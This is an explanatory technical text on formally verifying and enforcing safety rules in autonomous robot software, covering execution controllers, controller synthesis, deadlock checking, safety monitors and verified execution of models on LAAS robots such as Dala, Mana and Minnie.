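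R2C can check a rule about past events only if its state contains the relevant facts. It can check that a command comes after initialisation because it stores the report that the initialisation succeeded. To enforce a limit of three pictures in ten minutes, it would also need a counter and a clock.

R2C can only block commands or kill activities, so it can reject a request for a picture when the camera is too cold but can't turn on the heater. Killing an activity may leave the arm halfway between two safe postures, and the executive then has to take over.

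Finally, modules may not command one another directly, because R2C could not keep an accurate record of the state if requests bypassed it. Sending these requests through R2C adds a step to each one and makes them all depend on one program.

Modules can still exchange data without going through R2C. On Dala, as Bensalem and colleagues describe it, the obstacle-avoidance module regularly publishes a speed in a shared data area called a poster, and the wheel module reads and applies it. R2C handles the request that starts obstacle avoidance and the report that ends it, but it doesn't check the speeds in between because they are data rather than requests. R2C could forbid driving while the arm is out, but it couldn't reject a single dangerous speed during a drive it had accepted. Bensalem and colleagues built a successor to R2C with a modelling framework called BIP. This successor places the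 controller inside the functional level, where it can also coordinate the modules' internal steps.

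## How can a controller be built so that forbidden states cannot be reached?

Because R2C checks only the next state, it can accept a request that leads to a forbidden state later. Suppose a rover's arm takes ten seconds to extend, and the rules forbid driving when the arm is fully out but not while it is extending. Five seconds after the arm starts to move, the executive requests a drive. R2C accepts the request because the arm isn't fully out yet, and five seconds later the rover is driving with its arm out. R2C could then kill the drive, but the rover would already be in the forbidden state.

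Counting the arm as out from the moment it starts to move would again prevent this, but somebody has to notice the problem first. Controller synthesis automatically computes a controller that keeps a modelled system within its specification, and it derives such conditions from the model.

### Working backwards from the forbidden states

In a slightly more detailed model, the arm is stowed, unlocking, unstowing or unstowed. After a request to take the arm out, the arm module unlocks it and then automatically swings it out. The arm counts as unstowed until the module reports it back in place. The wheels are either stopped or turning, so the arm and wheels together have 4 × 2 = 8 states.

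The start of a drive and the start of unlocking are controllable, but the arm's next two steps are uncontrollable. The computation goes as follows:

1. Begin with the forbidden states. Here there is only one, "unstowed, turning".
2. Add every state from which an uncontrollable event leads into the set. The arm can finish unstowing on its own, so "unstowing, turning" joins the set.
3. Repeat the second step with the larger set. The arm can go from unlocking to unstowing on its own, so "unlocking, turning" joins too.
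4. Stop when a round adds nothing. The arm leaves "stowed, turning" only on request, and the wheels start only on request, so no other state joins.

| Arm | Wheels stopped | Wheels turning |
|---|---|---|
| Stowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Unlocking | Allowed | Added in the second round |
| Unstowing | Allowed | Added in the first round |
| Unstowed | Allowed | Forbidden from the start |

In symbols, with F for the forbidden states:

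- B₀ = F
- Bₖ₊₁ = Bₖ ∪ {s : some uncontrollable event leads from s into Bₖ}

Every round except the last adds at least one state, so the computation always ends. The controller then blocks every controllable event that leads into the final set, B, from outside it. The rover's specification named a single forbidden state, and to keep the rover out of it, the controller rejects a drive request while the arm is unlocking, unstowing or unstowed, and a request to take out the arm while the wheels are turning.

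*Safety Monitoring for Autonomous Systems* (Masson, 2019) traces the technique to work by Ramadge and Wonham in 1987 and lists later uses on manufacturing robots that share a space, on robot swarms and on a walking robot.

### The guarantee and its assumptions

In the model, a rover that starts outside B never enters it. The controller blocks every controllable event that would take the rover into B, and no uncontrollable event can take it there, because the state where that event begins would already be in B. The controller also blocks no more than it must. Uncontrollable events alone can lead from any state in B to a forbidden state, so any controller that guarantees safety has to keep the rover out of B. If the rover starts in B, no controller can guarantee safety, and the engineers have to change the robot or the rules.

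*Controller Synthesis* (Braberman, D'Ippolito and colleagues, 2013) describes the general guarantee that the controller achieves its goals for any behaviour of the environment that is consistent with the model. For example, R2C accepted drilling on a loose slope. Synthesis would have blocked it, but only if the model had included the slope and the slide.

The guarantee also depends on observability. Masson's thesis opens with a 2016 accident in a Californian shopping centre, where a security robot failed to detect a toddler who had fallen over, drove into him and slightly injured him. A controller synthesised on the assumption that the sensors detect every obstacle would have let the robot drive on.

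The model of the arm contains no durations, so the computation has to allow for the arm finishing at any moment. In reality, the rover might have plenty of time to stop its wheels before a ten-second movement ends. A timed model could permit driving during the movement, but it is harder to analyse.

### Building the rules into the modules

*Using Controller-Synthesis Techniques to Build Property-Enforcing Layers* (Altisen, Clodic and colleagues, 2003) uses synthesis to create a layer that enforces constraints between a robot's components, such as limits on access to shared resources. According to Bensalem and colleagues, its model of the robot's services leaves out the arguments and returned values.

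Researchers at LAAS and Verimag, a laboratory in Grenoble, took a different route and modelled the inside of the modules as well. Bensalem, Gallien and colleagues, in *Toward a More Dependable Software Architecture for Autonomous Robots*, introduced the approach in 2009. It uses BIP, a modelling framework whose name stands for behaviour, interactions and priorities:

- **Behaviour:** each component is a small state machine with variables. Its transitions have labels, called ports, through which other components can take part in them.
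- **Interactions:** connectors determine which transitions happen together and under what conditions. In a rendezvous, all the components have to be ready. In a broadcast, one component starts the interaction and any others that are ready join in.
- **Priorities:** when several interactions are possible, priority rules determine which goes first. For example, aborting an activity takes precedence over carrying out its next step.

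A program called the BIP engine runs the model on the robot. It works out which interactions are possible in the current state, applies the priorities, picks one interaction and triggers the components involved. These components carry out their transitions, report what they can do next and wait for the engine's next choice.

A tool generates each module's BIP components from its GenoM description, so nobody has to write the model by hand. The components' transitions run the module's existing C or C++ code. Each service gets a controller component with two variables: "active", which is true from the accepted request until the activity ends, and "done", which is true after the activity ends successfully.

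The developers then add safety rules as connectors. On Dala, these included:

- The navigation module may start driving to a target only after somebody has successfully set its speed and other parameters.
- The rover may not move while its high-resolution camera takes a picture, or take such a picture while it moves.
- A request to communicate with the orbiter aborts any movement.
- The battery module rejects a new consumer if the total power would exceed the capacity of the power bus.
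- The wheel module aborts a movement if the speed it reads is more than ten clock ticks old.

The last rule covers some of the data exchange that R2C couldn't check. It stops the rover from following an outdated speed command, but it doesn't limit the speed itself.

A lock that all the modules share lets only one request start at a time, so two conflicting requests can't slip through together.

Bensalem and colleagues call this controller synthesis, and Masson describes it as close to that idea. But the developers have to choose the right conditions, because the engine doesn't work backwards from forbidden states. The variable "active" makes this easier, because a rule that forbids driving while the service that deploys the arm is active also applies while the arm is still moving.

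### Finding deadlocks without visiting every state

Each connector adds a condition that has to hold before something can happen, and with enough of them, modules may end up waiting for each other. The researchers checked for this with D-Finder, a tool that analyses the components separately and then adds constraints on how their states can combine. It uses three formulas:

- **CI**, the component invariants, describe the states that each component can reach.
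- **II**, the interaction invariants, describe the limits that the connectors place on combinations of these states.
- **DIS** describes every combination in which no interaction is possible.

If no combination satisfies CI ∧ II ∧ DIS, the model can't deadlock. CI and II are true in every reachable state, but they may also be true in some unreachable ones. The check can therefore give a false alarm but can't overlook a deadlock in the model.

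Suppose the wheels and the camera share a power supply. Each device is idle or running, and the supply is free or taken. A device can start only if the supply is free, and starting takes it. A running device can end only if the supply is taken, and ending frees it. No interaction is possible in two of the eight combinations, when both devices are running and the supply is free, and when both are idle and the supply is taken.

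Initially, exactly one of these statements is true: "the wheels are running", "the camera is running", "the supply is free". Starting or stopping the wheels or camera always makes one statement false and another true, so exactly one remains true. The wheels and camera therefore can't both be running while the supply is free, which would make all three statements true, or both be idle while the supply is taken, which would make none true. This proof didn't require a search through the reachable states.

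In 2009, the researchers applied the method to four Dala modules and found several potential deadlocks. A further analysis of reachable states showed that none could occur. By 2013, the group had translated most of Dala's functional level. The table gives some of the results.

| Part of the model | Components | Lines of BIP code | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna | 20 | 1,645 | 14 seconds |
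| Navigation | 27 | 4,013 | 8 min 16 s |
| Wheels | 56 | 8,244 | 9 min 39 s |
| 3D map | 34 | 4,160 | 13 min 42 s |
| Laser, obstacle map, navigation, wheels and antenna together | 171 | 21,284 | 5 min 5 s |

The five modules together have 2.9 × 10⁹⁰ states. A search that visited a million states per second would need about 10⁷⁷ years to cover them all. Checking the five modules together took less time than checking the navigation module alone, probably because the researchers used an improved version of D-Finder for the group. With the earlier version, checking a group of three modules had taken more than 40 minutes.

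### The deadlocks on Dala

D-Finder found a deadlock in the navigation module that the designers had not expected. All timers had to advance together at each tick of a master clock, with ticks at least 10 milliseconds apart. One timer could not advance until the module had finished handling a request to stop. That request was waiting for two running activities to end, but they could not continue until a second timer advanced, and it could not advance without the first. The researchers changed the connector that synchronizes the timers so that the clock can tick without the first timer when that timer isn't ready.

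A safety rule caused another deadlock. To keep the rover from steering by an outdated map, the developers let the navigation module read the obstacle map only if it was recent enough. In the case that D-Finder found, the mapping module had finished its activities and the map had grown too old. The navigation module waited for a newer map, so its timer stopped, and the master clock stopped with it. The mapping module couldn't run without the clock, so it could never produce a new map.

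The first repair was a connector that aborted the drive whenever the map was too old. D-Finder then reported almost the same deadlock, because the drive might already be aborting and unable to take part in a second abort. The repair that worked aborts the drive if it is under way and otherwise lets the navigation module continue.

The deadlock required somebody to initialise the navigation module, start a drive, soon initialise the module again and abort the second initialisation almost at once. A tester could easily miss that unusual sequence. The example also supports an objection to execution controllers, that a rule meant to prevent harm can bring the whole robot to a halt. An offline check for deadlocks answers this part of the objection well, and it caught a faulty repair as well as the original mistake. But D-Finder looked for global deadlocks, in which no interaction is possible,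 so it would not report a module that is stuck forever while the others carry on.

### The cost of running the model

The researchers compared the BIP version with the original GenoM modules on a short mission, in which Dala visited one location and returned. Averaged over five runs, BIP used about ten times as much processor time, and the processor load near the end of the mission was 52%, compared with 6.3% for the original modules. The mission took about four and a half minutes with either version. BIP added only about four seconds, because Dala spent most of the time driving, turning its cameras and sending pictures.

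Much of the load was avoidable. The engine recalculated all possible interactions in every cycle and kept running even when there was nothing to do. Limiting it to 25 cycles per second halved the load.

These figures show that BIP was practical on Dala's two Pentium 4 processors, but they exclude the work of checking the safety rules, which the researchers removed from the model to make the comparison fair. The researchers also reported average processor use and mission time but not the longest delay before the engine blocks a command, whereas R2C, which did much less, had a measured cycle time.

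Blanquart, Bensalem and colleagues (2011) report in *MARAE* on a project that also tried the approach on a simulated Earth-observation satellite. They considered both trials successful, but thought that the generated code's real-time performance still needed work and that the code and tools needed qualification before use in space programmes.

### Sending requests at the wrong moment

The proofs apply to the model, so the same project also tested the software built from it. Powell and colleagues made 300 faulty versions of a valid exploration mission for Dala by randomly deleting, inserting or reordering requests. The executive rejected seven outright. The other 293 ran on a simulated robot, because badly timed requests might have damaged the real one.

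The functional level had to enforce 21 safety properties. For each relevant request, a program compared the robot's response with the property and checked for missed violations, where the robot carried out an activity it should have rejected or interrupted, and wrong interventions, where it blocked an activity the property allowed. The researchers tested the original GenoM software, an early BIP version and a corrected BIP version.

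| Version | Runs that hung | Runs with a missed violation | Runs with a wrong intervention | Runs without any of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenoM | 0 | 74 | 5 | 74.1% |
| Early BIP | 42 | 40 | 0 | 72.7% |
| Corrected BIP | 1 | 11 | 0 | 95.9% |

GenoM's missed violations are unsurprising, since it had no built-in protection for two of the four families of properties. The early BIP version was supposed to cover all four but did slightly worse overall. It often hung, and it never enforced the rules about which activities must come first, because someone had accidentally omitted the connector for them from the model. A deadlock check can't detect such an omission, because leaving out a rule removes a condition and, if anything, makes deadlock less likely.

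The corrected version hung in one run, for a different reason. The program that turned the BIP model into code had a defect, so the running software did not match the model the researchers had proved correct.

Powell and colleagues attribute all 11 missed violations in the corrected version to their measurements. They recorded requests and replies at the boundary of the functional level, where two nearly simultaneous events can appear in the wrong order. If they are right, 292 of the 293 runs were free of errors. But the same problem could make a real violation look like correct behaviour, as they acknowledge. The developers had also used the results from the early version to correct the software, so its good score on the same 293 missions is partly due to fixing faults that these tests had already revealed.

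The corrected version is still evidence that a functional level built this way can resist badly timed requests much better than the original modules. The tests were also necessary, because they exposed a missing rule and a faulty translation that the formal analysis had not caught.

### Rules that are safe but too strict

Neither BIP version blocked an activity that the properties allowed, but the properties themselves can still be too strict for the robot to do its work.

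Suppose a cautious engineer adds an uncontrollable event to the arm model, in which vibration can shake a stowed arm loose during any drive. The state "stowed, turning" then joins the set B, which now contains every state with turning wheels, so the synthesised controller rejects all drive requests. This controller is safe and free of deadlock, since the arm can still move in and out, but the rover can't go anywhere. Adding an uncontrollable event or a forbidden state can only enlarge B or leave it unchanged, so such additions never give the robot more freedom.

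Machin, Guiochet and colleagues (2018), in *SMOF*, deal with this by making usefulness part of the specification. Their Safety Monitoring Framework, also developed at LAAS, produces rules for a safety monitor that is independent of the robot's main control software and can intervene in its behaviour. LAAS-CNRS's *Safety monitors for critical autonomous systems* describes the method, which has four steps:

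1. Engineers carry out a systematic hazard analysis and turn each hazard into an invariant, a condition that must always be true.
2. They model the variables that the monitor can observe and the interventions it can make, such as braking. Each intervention has preconditions and effects.
3. The tool identifies the alert states, from which the next step could violate the invariant. These form a safety margin in which the monitor has to act.
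4. A search program tries assigning interventions to the alert states, and the model checker NuSMV tests whether the result is both safe and permissive.

Permissive means that the robot can still reach the states it needs for its work. Suppose a robot must not have its arm extended while it drives above a speed limit, but should still be able to drive fast with the arm folded. In a temporal logic where A means "on every path" and E means "on some path", the two requirements are:

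- AG ¬(extended ∧ over the limit)
- AG EF (folded ∧ over the limit)

The second formula means that, whatever has happened so far, the robot can still reach a state where it drives fast with its arm folded. This rules out a monitor that shuts the robot down permanently.

### The arm of a factory robot

Masson describes this case for a Kuka mobile manufacturing robot. SMOF found a strategy that was safe but not permissive when braking was the only intervention. With a second intervention available, it found one that was both safe and permissive.

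A simplified version with six states shows why. The arm is folded or extended, and the speed is well below the limit, near it or over it. Suppose the monitor can only brake. If the robot is over the limit with its arm folded, the arm might extend before the brakes have slowed the robot down. The monitor therefore has to brake as soon as the speed comes near the limit, even with the arm folded, so the robot can never drive fast. If the monitor can also keep the arm folded, this strategy works:

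| Arm | Well below the limit | Near the limit | Over the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folded | No action | Keep the arm folded | Keep the arm folded |
| Extended | No action | Brake | Forbidden |

The robot can now reach every state except the forbidden one. The monitor has to start holding the arm when the robot is near the limit, because the robot might otherwise cross the limit and extend its arm at the same moment.

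The strategy depends on the width of the "near" range. Suppose the limit is 1.5 metres per second, the robot can accelerate by 1 metre per second every second, and the brakes take half a second to act. The robot's speed can rise by 0.5 metres per second before the brakes act, so the range has to begin at 1 metre per second or lower. If the range were narrower, the real robot could exceed the limit despite the proof. A much wider range would trigger the brakes more often than necessary.

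By default, SMOF requires the robot to keep access to a large set of states. LAAS-CNRS reports that this requirement is very demanding and is often why the tool finds no solution. Engineers can instead state which functions the robot needs. For instance, a robot that always parks before using its arm does not need to drive at moderate speed with the arm extended. *Tuning permissiveness of active safety monitors for autonomous systems* (Masson, Guiochet and colleagues, 2018) found that such tailored requirements allow more strategies. In the Kuka case, the tailored requirement added a second strategy to the one found with the default.

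This lets engineers detect overly strict rules before they build the monitor, so it answers the objection better than a deadlock check alone. But permissiveness only means that a useful course of action exists. The planner still has to find it, and the monitor may interrupt the robot so often that a mission takes far too long.

The available interventions matter as much as the rules. Many monitors can only switch the robot off, which would leave a person trapped if the robot were crushing them against an object. Masson cites a study by Malm and colleagues in which most accidents between people and robots were of this kind.

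SMOF also synthesises a strategy for each invariant separately, so engineers have to check afterwards whether the strategies conflict. Masson gives the example of a car with one rule to brake when it is too close to the car in front and another to speed up when it is too close to the car behind. Each rule makes sense alone, but in dense traffic both conditions can be true at once.

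## Can the same formal model be both verified and executed?

One test mission on Dala hung because the running code did not quite match the verified BIP model. The difference can be much larger when people write the model and the program separately, as happened with the Remote Agent. A proof carries over from a model to a program only if everything the program can do is also possible in the model.

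Suppose a model checker confirms that the toy rover never drives with its arm out. A programmer then writes the controller in C++ and stores the arm's position in a variable that starts at 0, which happens to stand for "stowed". If somebody switches the rover on with its arm out, the controller will accept drive requests until the arm module sends its first report. The proof is still correct for the model, but the model didn't include this starting state.

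*Hippo*, a 2021 paper by Hladik, Ingrand and colleagues, describes a dangerous gap between what designers want to express, what they verify and how the final code behaves. Designers can narrow this gap by deriving tests from the verified model and running them on the code. RoboStar, a research group at the University of York, did this for a small Segway robot. The group modelled the robot's control software in RoboChart, a state-machine language, and checked the model. It then used mutation testing, in which a tool makes small changes to the model and looks for sequences of events that reveal each change. These sequences become tests for the program.

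The researchers also wanted a simulation, but the robot's code mixed the control logic with hardware-specific commands that the simulator didn't support. They had to rewrite the code entirely, so there were two programs to compare with the model. RoboStar's language RoboSim is meant to avoid such rewriting. An engineer describes the software as a repeated cycle of reading inputs, computing and writing outputs, and a tool generates the simulation code.

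Tests cover only the runs that somebody tries, so the LAAS researchers wanted a closer connection between the model and the program. They generate both from one specification, and can also run the model itself on the robot.

### From a module description to a Fiacre model

The specification is the description a developer writes for GenoM3, the latest version of the tool LAAS uses to build its modules. It lists a module's services, periodic tasks and shared data. The developer also supplies short pieces of C or C++ called codels. For each codel, the specification gives the data it reads and writes, the steps that may follow it, and the longest time it may take.

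Foughali, Berthomieu and colleagues (2016), in *Model Checking Real-Time Properties on the Functional Layer of Autonomous Robots*, give the example of a service that drives the LAAS robot Mana to a target. Its normal course has four steps:

1. Store the target (at most 50 milliseconds).
2. Copy the latest position and map (at most 50 milliseconds).
3. Compute a speed that avoids obstacles (at most 200 milliseconds).
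4. Publish the speed for the wheel module (at most 50 milliseconds), wait for the next period and return to step 2.

Copying the map first means that no other module has to wait for it during the long computation in step 3.

GenoM3 fills in templates with information from the description. Some templates produce the running module, and another produces a model in Fiacre, a formal language for processes with states, shared variables and time limits. This model omits the C++ code and represents each codel as a state that the process leaves at any moment up to the time limit, for any of the permitted next steps. A codel that needs data another codel may be using also gets a waiting state.

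The model checker covers both a blocked path and a free one, whatever the real map looks like. A proof about the model holds for any code inside the codels, as long as the code finishes in time and uses only the data in its description. The proof doesn't establish that the computed speed is sensible.

### An emergency stop as a time Petri net

A compiler translates Fiacre into an extended time Petri net, which the LAAS toolbox TINA can analyse. A Petri net consists of transitions and places that hold tokens. A transition is ready when each of its input places holds a token. When it fires, it removes those tokens and puts new ones into its output places.

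In a time Petri net, each transition also has a time interval. A transition with the interval [10, 40] milliseconds can't fire until it has been ready for 10 milliseconds, and it must fire by 40 milliseconds unless another transition takes its token first.

Suppose a robot has to stop when its laser scanner falls silent. The net has three places, Watching, Stopping and Stopped, and one token, which starts in Watching. There are three transitions:

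- **Scan** takes the token out of Watching and puts it back. Its interval is [80, 120].
- **Timeout** moves the token from Watching to Stopping. Its interval is [200, 200].
- **Brake** moves the token from Stopping to Stopped. Its interval is [10, 40].

Each scan removes the token for an instant, which restarts the clocks of both Scan and Timeout. With these numbers the robot never stops, because a new scan always arrives within 120 milliseconds. Suppose a busy processor can delay the scans, so the interval for Scan becomes [80, 250]. Timeout can then fire before the next scan, in which case the robot has stopped at most 240 milliseconds after the last scan.

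Since time is continuous, a scan could arrive after 80.1 milliseconds, 80.11 milliseconds and so on without end. No program can visit all these states separately. TINA groups them into state classes, each of which combines a position of the tokens with inequalities for the times at which transitions can fire. The net with delayed scans has three:

| Class | Token in | Possible firing times (ms) | Next class |
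|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Watching | 80 ≤ Scan ≤ 250, Timeout = 200 | 1 after a scan, 2 after a timeout |
| 2 | Stopping | 10 ≤ Brake ≤ 40 | 3 |
| 3 | Stopped | None | None |

These three classes cover every possible timing.

To check a deadline, the Fiacre compiler adds an observer to the model, an extra process that starts a clock at one event and enters an error state if a second event comes too late. TINA then only has to check whether the error state is reachable. It is unreachable if the deadline for braking is 40 milliseconds after the timeout, but with a deadline of 39 milliseconds, TINA would find a run that reaches it.

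### What TINA proved about two robots

Mana's navigation software has four modules, which control the wheels, read the laser, build a map and choose the speed. They contain 27 services, more than 35 codels and nine threads. Foughali and colleagues analysed them on an ordinary computer with 8 gigabytes of memory.

| Property | Part of the software | State classes | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wheel module's periodic tasks finish within their periods | One module | 10,857,940 | 18 minutes |
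| All services have ended when the map module shuts down | One module | 125,606 | 4 seconds |
| A stop request ends speed tracking within 72 milliseconds | Four modules | 1,484,091 | 3 minutes |

All three properties were true. For the last one, TINA found a counterexample at 71 milliseconds, so 72 is the smallest whole number of milliseconds for which it holds. At 2 metres per second, Mana can travel 14 centimetres before the motors receive the order to stop, not including the braking distance.

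The researchers kept the analysis manageable by stating the first property in terms of a forbidden state. In the model, a timer raises a flag at the start of every period, and the task lowers the flag when it begins its work. If the flag is raised during the work, the task has overrun. TINA can look for this state with coarser classes than a property about durations would need.

Each module met its periods when analysed alone. When the four were combined, every periodic task except the one that chooses the speed could overrun, because codels in different modules had to wait for the same data. Testing the modules separately could not have revealed this problem. TINA also proved that none of the tasks would wait forever. Doubling the period of the task that sends speeds to the motors was enough to keep that task on time.

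But the larger model covers fewer situations. For a single module, the researchers added a client process that can send any request at any time, while for the four modules together they modeled only one navigation scenario, with a stop request added at an arbitrary moment. They also assumed that each task has its own processor core, but few robots have enough cores for this. *Formal Verification of Complex Robotic Systems on Resource-Constrained Platforms* describes a later translation that includes the scheduler, so engineers can check the tasks for a given computer.

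Dal Zilio, Hladik and colleagues (2021), in *Hippo and GenoM*, report scheduling errors on the LAAS robot Minnie when its laser module had fewer than three cores. They also found that 141 milliseconds can pass before Minnie begins to brake, during which it travels 85 centimetres. That distance implies a speed of about 6 metres per second; at its top speed of 8 metres per second, Minnie would travel 1.13 metres. The slowest codel takes 43 milliseconds, so an engineer who estimated the delay from that codel alone would underestimate it by a factor of about three.

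### Running the model with Hippo

The program Hippo executes models written in the Fiacre language on the robot. LAAS added two features to the language for this purpose. An event port lets something outside the model, such as an incoming request, trigger a transition. A task starts a C or C++ function in a separate thread and enables a transition when the function returns.

When Mana's driving service reaches step 3 in such a model, Hippo starts the codel that computes the speed. The codel's return value determines whether the service publishes a speed, handles a blocked path, or ends. Hippo keeps track of the states, locks and clocks, while the codels do the numerical work.

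LAAS's *Presentation of the FIACRE/Hippo experiment* explains how the executed model differs from the one for TINA. Both come from the same template file, and there are three main differences:

| Part of the model | For TINA | For Hippo |
|---|---|---|
| Codel | Uses up any amount of time within its limit | Runs the developer's code |
| Next step | Every permitted possibility | The one that the code returns |
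| Requests | Come from a model of the client | Come from the real client |

In each row, the run on the robot is one of the possibilities that TINA explores, so a property that holds for all of them also holds on the robot. Dal Zilio, Hladik and colleagues (2023) describe how every execution corresponds to a trace in the specification in *A formal toolchain for offline and run-time verification of robotic systems*.

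The argument fails if a codel exceeds its time limit. If step 3 takes 300 milliseconds instead of 200, the robot is on a run that TINA didn't check. Hippo can't make the code finish faster, but it can detect the problem. On Minnie, it reported tasks that overran their periods and modules that might be reading data before it was written. Engineers can then correct the code or repeat the proof with a longer limit.

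Minnie's model has 197 tasks and 1,780 transitions. Hippo ran the whole model in one process at 10,000 cycles per second, with a processor load about 5 to 10% above that of the normal GenoM3 modules. This increase is much smaller than the tenfold increase in processor time that BIP caused on Dala, though the two experiments used different robots and computers.

### Stopping the robot from within the model

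Engineers can also add processes that intervene. LAAS added one to Minnie that closely resembles the net with the silent laser. It waits for each new scan, and if none arrives for 200 milliseconds, it signals the wheel module's process to stop the current movement. The module then sets the speed to zero without its usual gradual deceleration.

The researchers tested this by inserting delays into the laser module, and the robot made emergency stops. A delay of 100 milliseconds didn't always trigger one, because the processing time varies and the next scan could still arrive within the limit. At top speed, Minnie travels 1.6 metres in 200 milliseconds, so the limit is a compromise between stopping too late and stopping unnecessarily.

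Unlike R2C, which works outside the modules and receives only requests and reports, this monitor works inside the model and can react to the internal step that updates the laser data. But it also adds a new condition that stops the wheel module, so engineers have to repeat earlier proofs about the module, which do not automatically cover the version with the monitor.

### How far to trust the translators

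According to LAAS, the control flow of the code that Hippo runs is identical "in every detail" to the behaviour of the compiled model. This is true only if the GenoM3 template, the Fiacre compiler, Hippo itself and the operating system's scheduler all work correctly.

An error in the template is less serious than an error in Hippo. If the template omits the lock that keeps two codels from using the map at the same time, the mistake appears in both models. Hippo would run the two codels together, but TINA can find a state in which both are running, so a check of the lock exposes the mistake. With an error in Hippo, the robot could do something that TINA had ruled out. An error of this kind caused the hang on Dala.

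Dal Zilio and colleagues looked for such errors by checking that the robot's recorded runs were possible in the model. This is testing, so it could miss a rare mismatch. LAAS also argues that observers would notice if the robot behaved differently under Hippo than under its ordinary modules, but adds that this "is not a formal proof".

Stronger evidence is possible for parts of the chain. *Runtime Verification of Timed Properties in Autonomous Robots* presents a translation from GenoM3 to a real-time version of BIP, and the translation's designers describe it as sound. CopilotVerifier proves that each monitor's code matches its source, but this approach is harder to apply to a robot's modules because they are much larger.

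Building a translator can also be useful before anyone uses it to prove anything. To build theirs, Foughali and colleagues had to settle exactly what the GenoM3 modules do in each situation, and they found and fixed bugs in the process.

### PLEXIL and the meaning of a plan

The executive chooses which requests to send to the modules, which carry them out. A proof about the executive also requires a language with one exact meaning. PLEXIL, the NASA plan language, represents a plan as a tree of nodes. A node can issue a command, set a variable or group other nodes. Each node is always in one of seven states: inactive, waiting, executing, finishing, failing, iteration ended or finished.

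The plan's author writes conditions that determine how a node changes state. For example, a node that commands the rover to drive enters the waiting state when the node above it begins to execute. When its start condition is true, the executive tests a precondition, such as "the arm is stowed". If the precondition holds, the node begins to execute; otherwise its iteration ends in failure. If an invariant becomes false during the drive, the node enters the failing state while the executive aborts the command. After an iteration ends, a repeat condition determines whether the node waits for another iteration or finishes.

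All nodes that can change state do so together, based on the same readings, and the executive finishes these changes before accepting new events. Dowek, Muñoz and Păsăreanu published a formal analysis framework for the language in 2007. Using definitions written for the theorem prover PVS, they proved that plans are deterministic, meaning that the same sequence of external events always leads to the same execution. Test results are therefore repeatable, which was not true of the Remote Agent's executive.

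Rocha, Muñoz and colleagues later wrote the rules in Maude, a language in which a formal definition can run as a program, so the same definition can be used both to simulate a plan and to check it. The executive that NASA runs on its vehicles is a separate C++ program, and the formal version serves only as a reference for it. *PROSKILL* describes the 2007 framework as formal but ad hoc, and instead executes the model itself.

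### A take-off in ProSkill

Programs in ProSkill, Ingrand's language for executives, consist of skills, and a translator turns each skill into a Fiacre process. The take-off skill for a drone has five main parts:

- **Precondition:** nothing else controls the drone's motion, it is on the ground, its battery is good and its position is valid.
- **Start:** the state variable "motion" changes from "free" to "controlled".
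- **Invariant:** motion stays controlled and the battery does not become critical.
- **Duration:** between 1 and 3 seconds.
- **Outcomes:** the drone reaches its altitude, remains on the ground, or is in the air in an unsafe condition.

The Fiacre process for TINA needs only two states, idle and running. When another skill calls it, the process tests the precondition and either starts or returns. Once the process is running, TINA explores each of the three outcomes at any time from 1 to 3 seconds, an interruption at any moment, and an immediate end if the invariant fails. In the version for Hippo, the running state calls the real take-off function and waits for its result.

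The translator adds a standard set of properties, so a programmer gets some checks without writing any formulas. One checks whether a skill can take longer than its stated duration. The programmer had specified 60 to 120 seconds for the complete survey mission, but TINA showed that it could take longer, because it waits for a valid position before take-off with no time limit. Whether that is a mistake depends on what the programmer wanted, but the program does not match its specification.

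The mission has six basic skills, one main program and a battery monitor, and its Fiacre model has 1,400 lines. On one processor core, TINA took 112 hours and 17 minutes to construct all 1,545,614,784 state classes. A run this long is acceptable for a mission that stays the same for a year, but useless for a plan that changes every hour.

The search is large partly because the model allows a battery update, a position update or an interruption at any time. An engineer who knows that the battery can't become good again in flight could exclude updates in which it does. This can make the search smaller, but the proof then depends on that assumption.

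### Behaviour trees with a fixed meaning

Ingrand later applied the same method to behaviour trees, which more programmers know. His tool, BT2Fiacre, turns each node of a tree into a Fiacre process. To tick a child, a parent node writes its own name in the child's record. The child does its work, sets its status to success, failure or running, and clears the name to return control.

The translation forced Ingrand to settle questions that behaviour trees often leave open. Suppose a drone searches for an object with its camera while it flies from point to point. A Parallel node runs both activities and succeeds as soon as the camera finds the object, while the flight is still running. Ingrand explains in *Documentation for BT2Fiacre* that programmers of different engines have had to choose for themselves what happens to the flight. If an engine lets it continue, the drone may receive a command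 to return home while it is still heading for the next point. BT2Fiacre has one explicit setting for stopping the remaining activities and another for waiting until they end.

For a drone mission with 38 nodes, TINA constructed 49,196,302 state classes in about 76 minutes. Among other properties, Ingrand checked that the tree activates the landing command within two ticks after it measures a critical battery level, which TINA confirmed in 49 seconds. This check used a version of the model in which every node takes one tick, because in the default version the entire tree takes no time between ticks.

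The property concerns only the command to land. If the flight module crashes, the tree can still activate "land" on time while the drone stays in the air. Similarly, Ingrand asked whether the drone could fly higher than 6 metres, and TINA proved that a variable for the flight level never exceeds 3. The tree doubles this level to set the height of its survey points. The real drone stays at or below 6 metres only if its controller reaches those points without overshooting.

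Verification is also useful when it shows that a property is false. Ingrand translated other researchers' example of a Mars rover that unfolds its solar panels to charge and has to fold them in a storm. TINA found a state in which the panels are unfolded during a storm. The model had 20,783 classes and took about half a second to build.

The largest example was the tree from Nav2, a widely used navigation package for ROS 2. It produced 171,656,098 classes in about 96 minutes. Nav2 also has its own kinds of nodes, such as Recovery, which runs a repair action if the main action fails and then tries the main action again. Ingrand used TINA to check small trees that each contain only one such node. The checks confirmed that Recovery fails immediately when the repair action fails and succeeds when the main action succeeds.

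He acknowledges that the translator, BT2Fiacre, may contain bugs, but answers that its users can check each kind of node against a short specification. Such a check would reveal a wrongly translated Recovery node, but not an error that appears only when particular nodes interact.

### When the model has too many states

The number of nodes in a tree is a poor guide to how hard it is to analyse. Ingrand notes that some very large trees have few reachable states, while a simple one with many loops and parallel branches can be impossible to analyse. Running several trees together multiplies the number of possible states. He also rules out model checking for trees that change during the mission, such as when a planner keeps rewriting them. Hippo could still run and monitor a new tree, since translating and compiling it is almost instantaneous, but without the offline proof.

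Engineers can also simplify the model for TINA and keep the full version for Hippo. This makes the search smaller, but the two models are no longer equivalent, so someone has to show that the simplification hides no errors. Or they can prove only the most important properties and estimate the rest. In *A Two-Step Hybrid Approach for Verifying Real-Time Robotic Systems*, Foughali (2020) first tests a condition that guarantees the critical tasks meet their deadlines, then uses statistical model checking, which samples simulated runs, for other properties of a drone.

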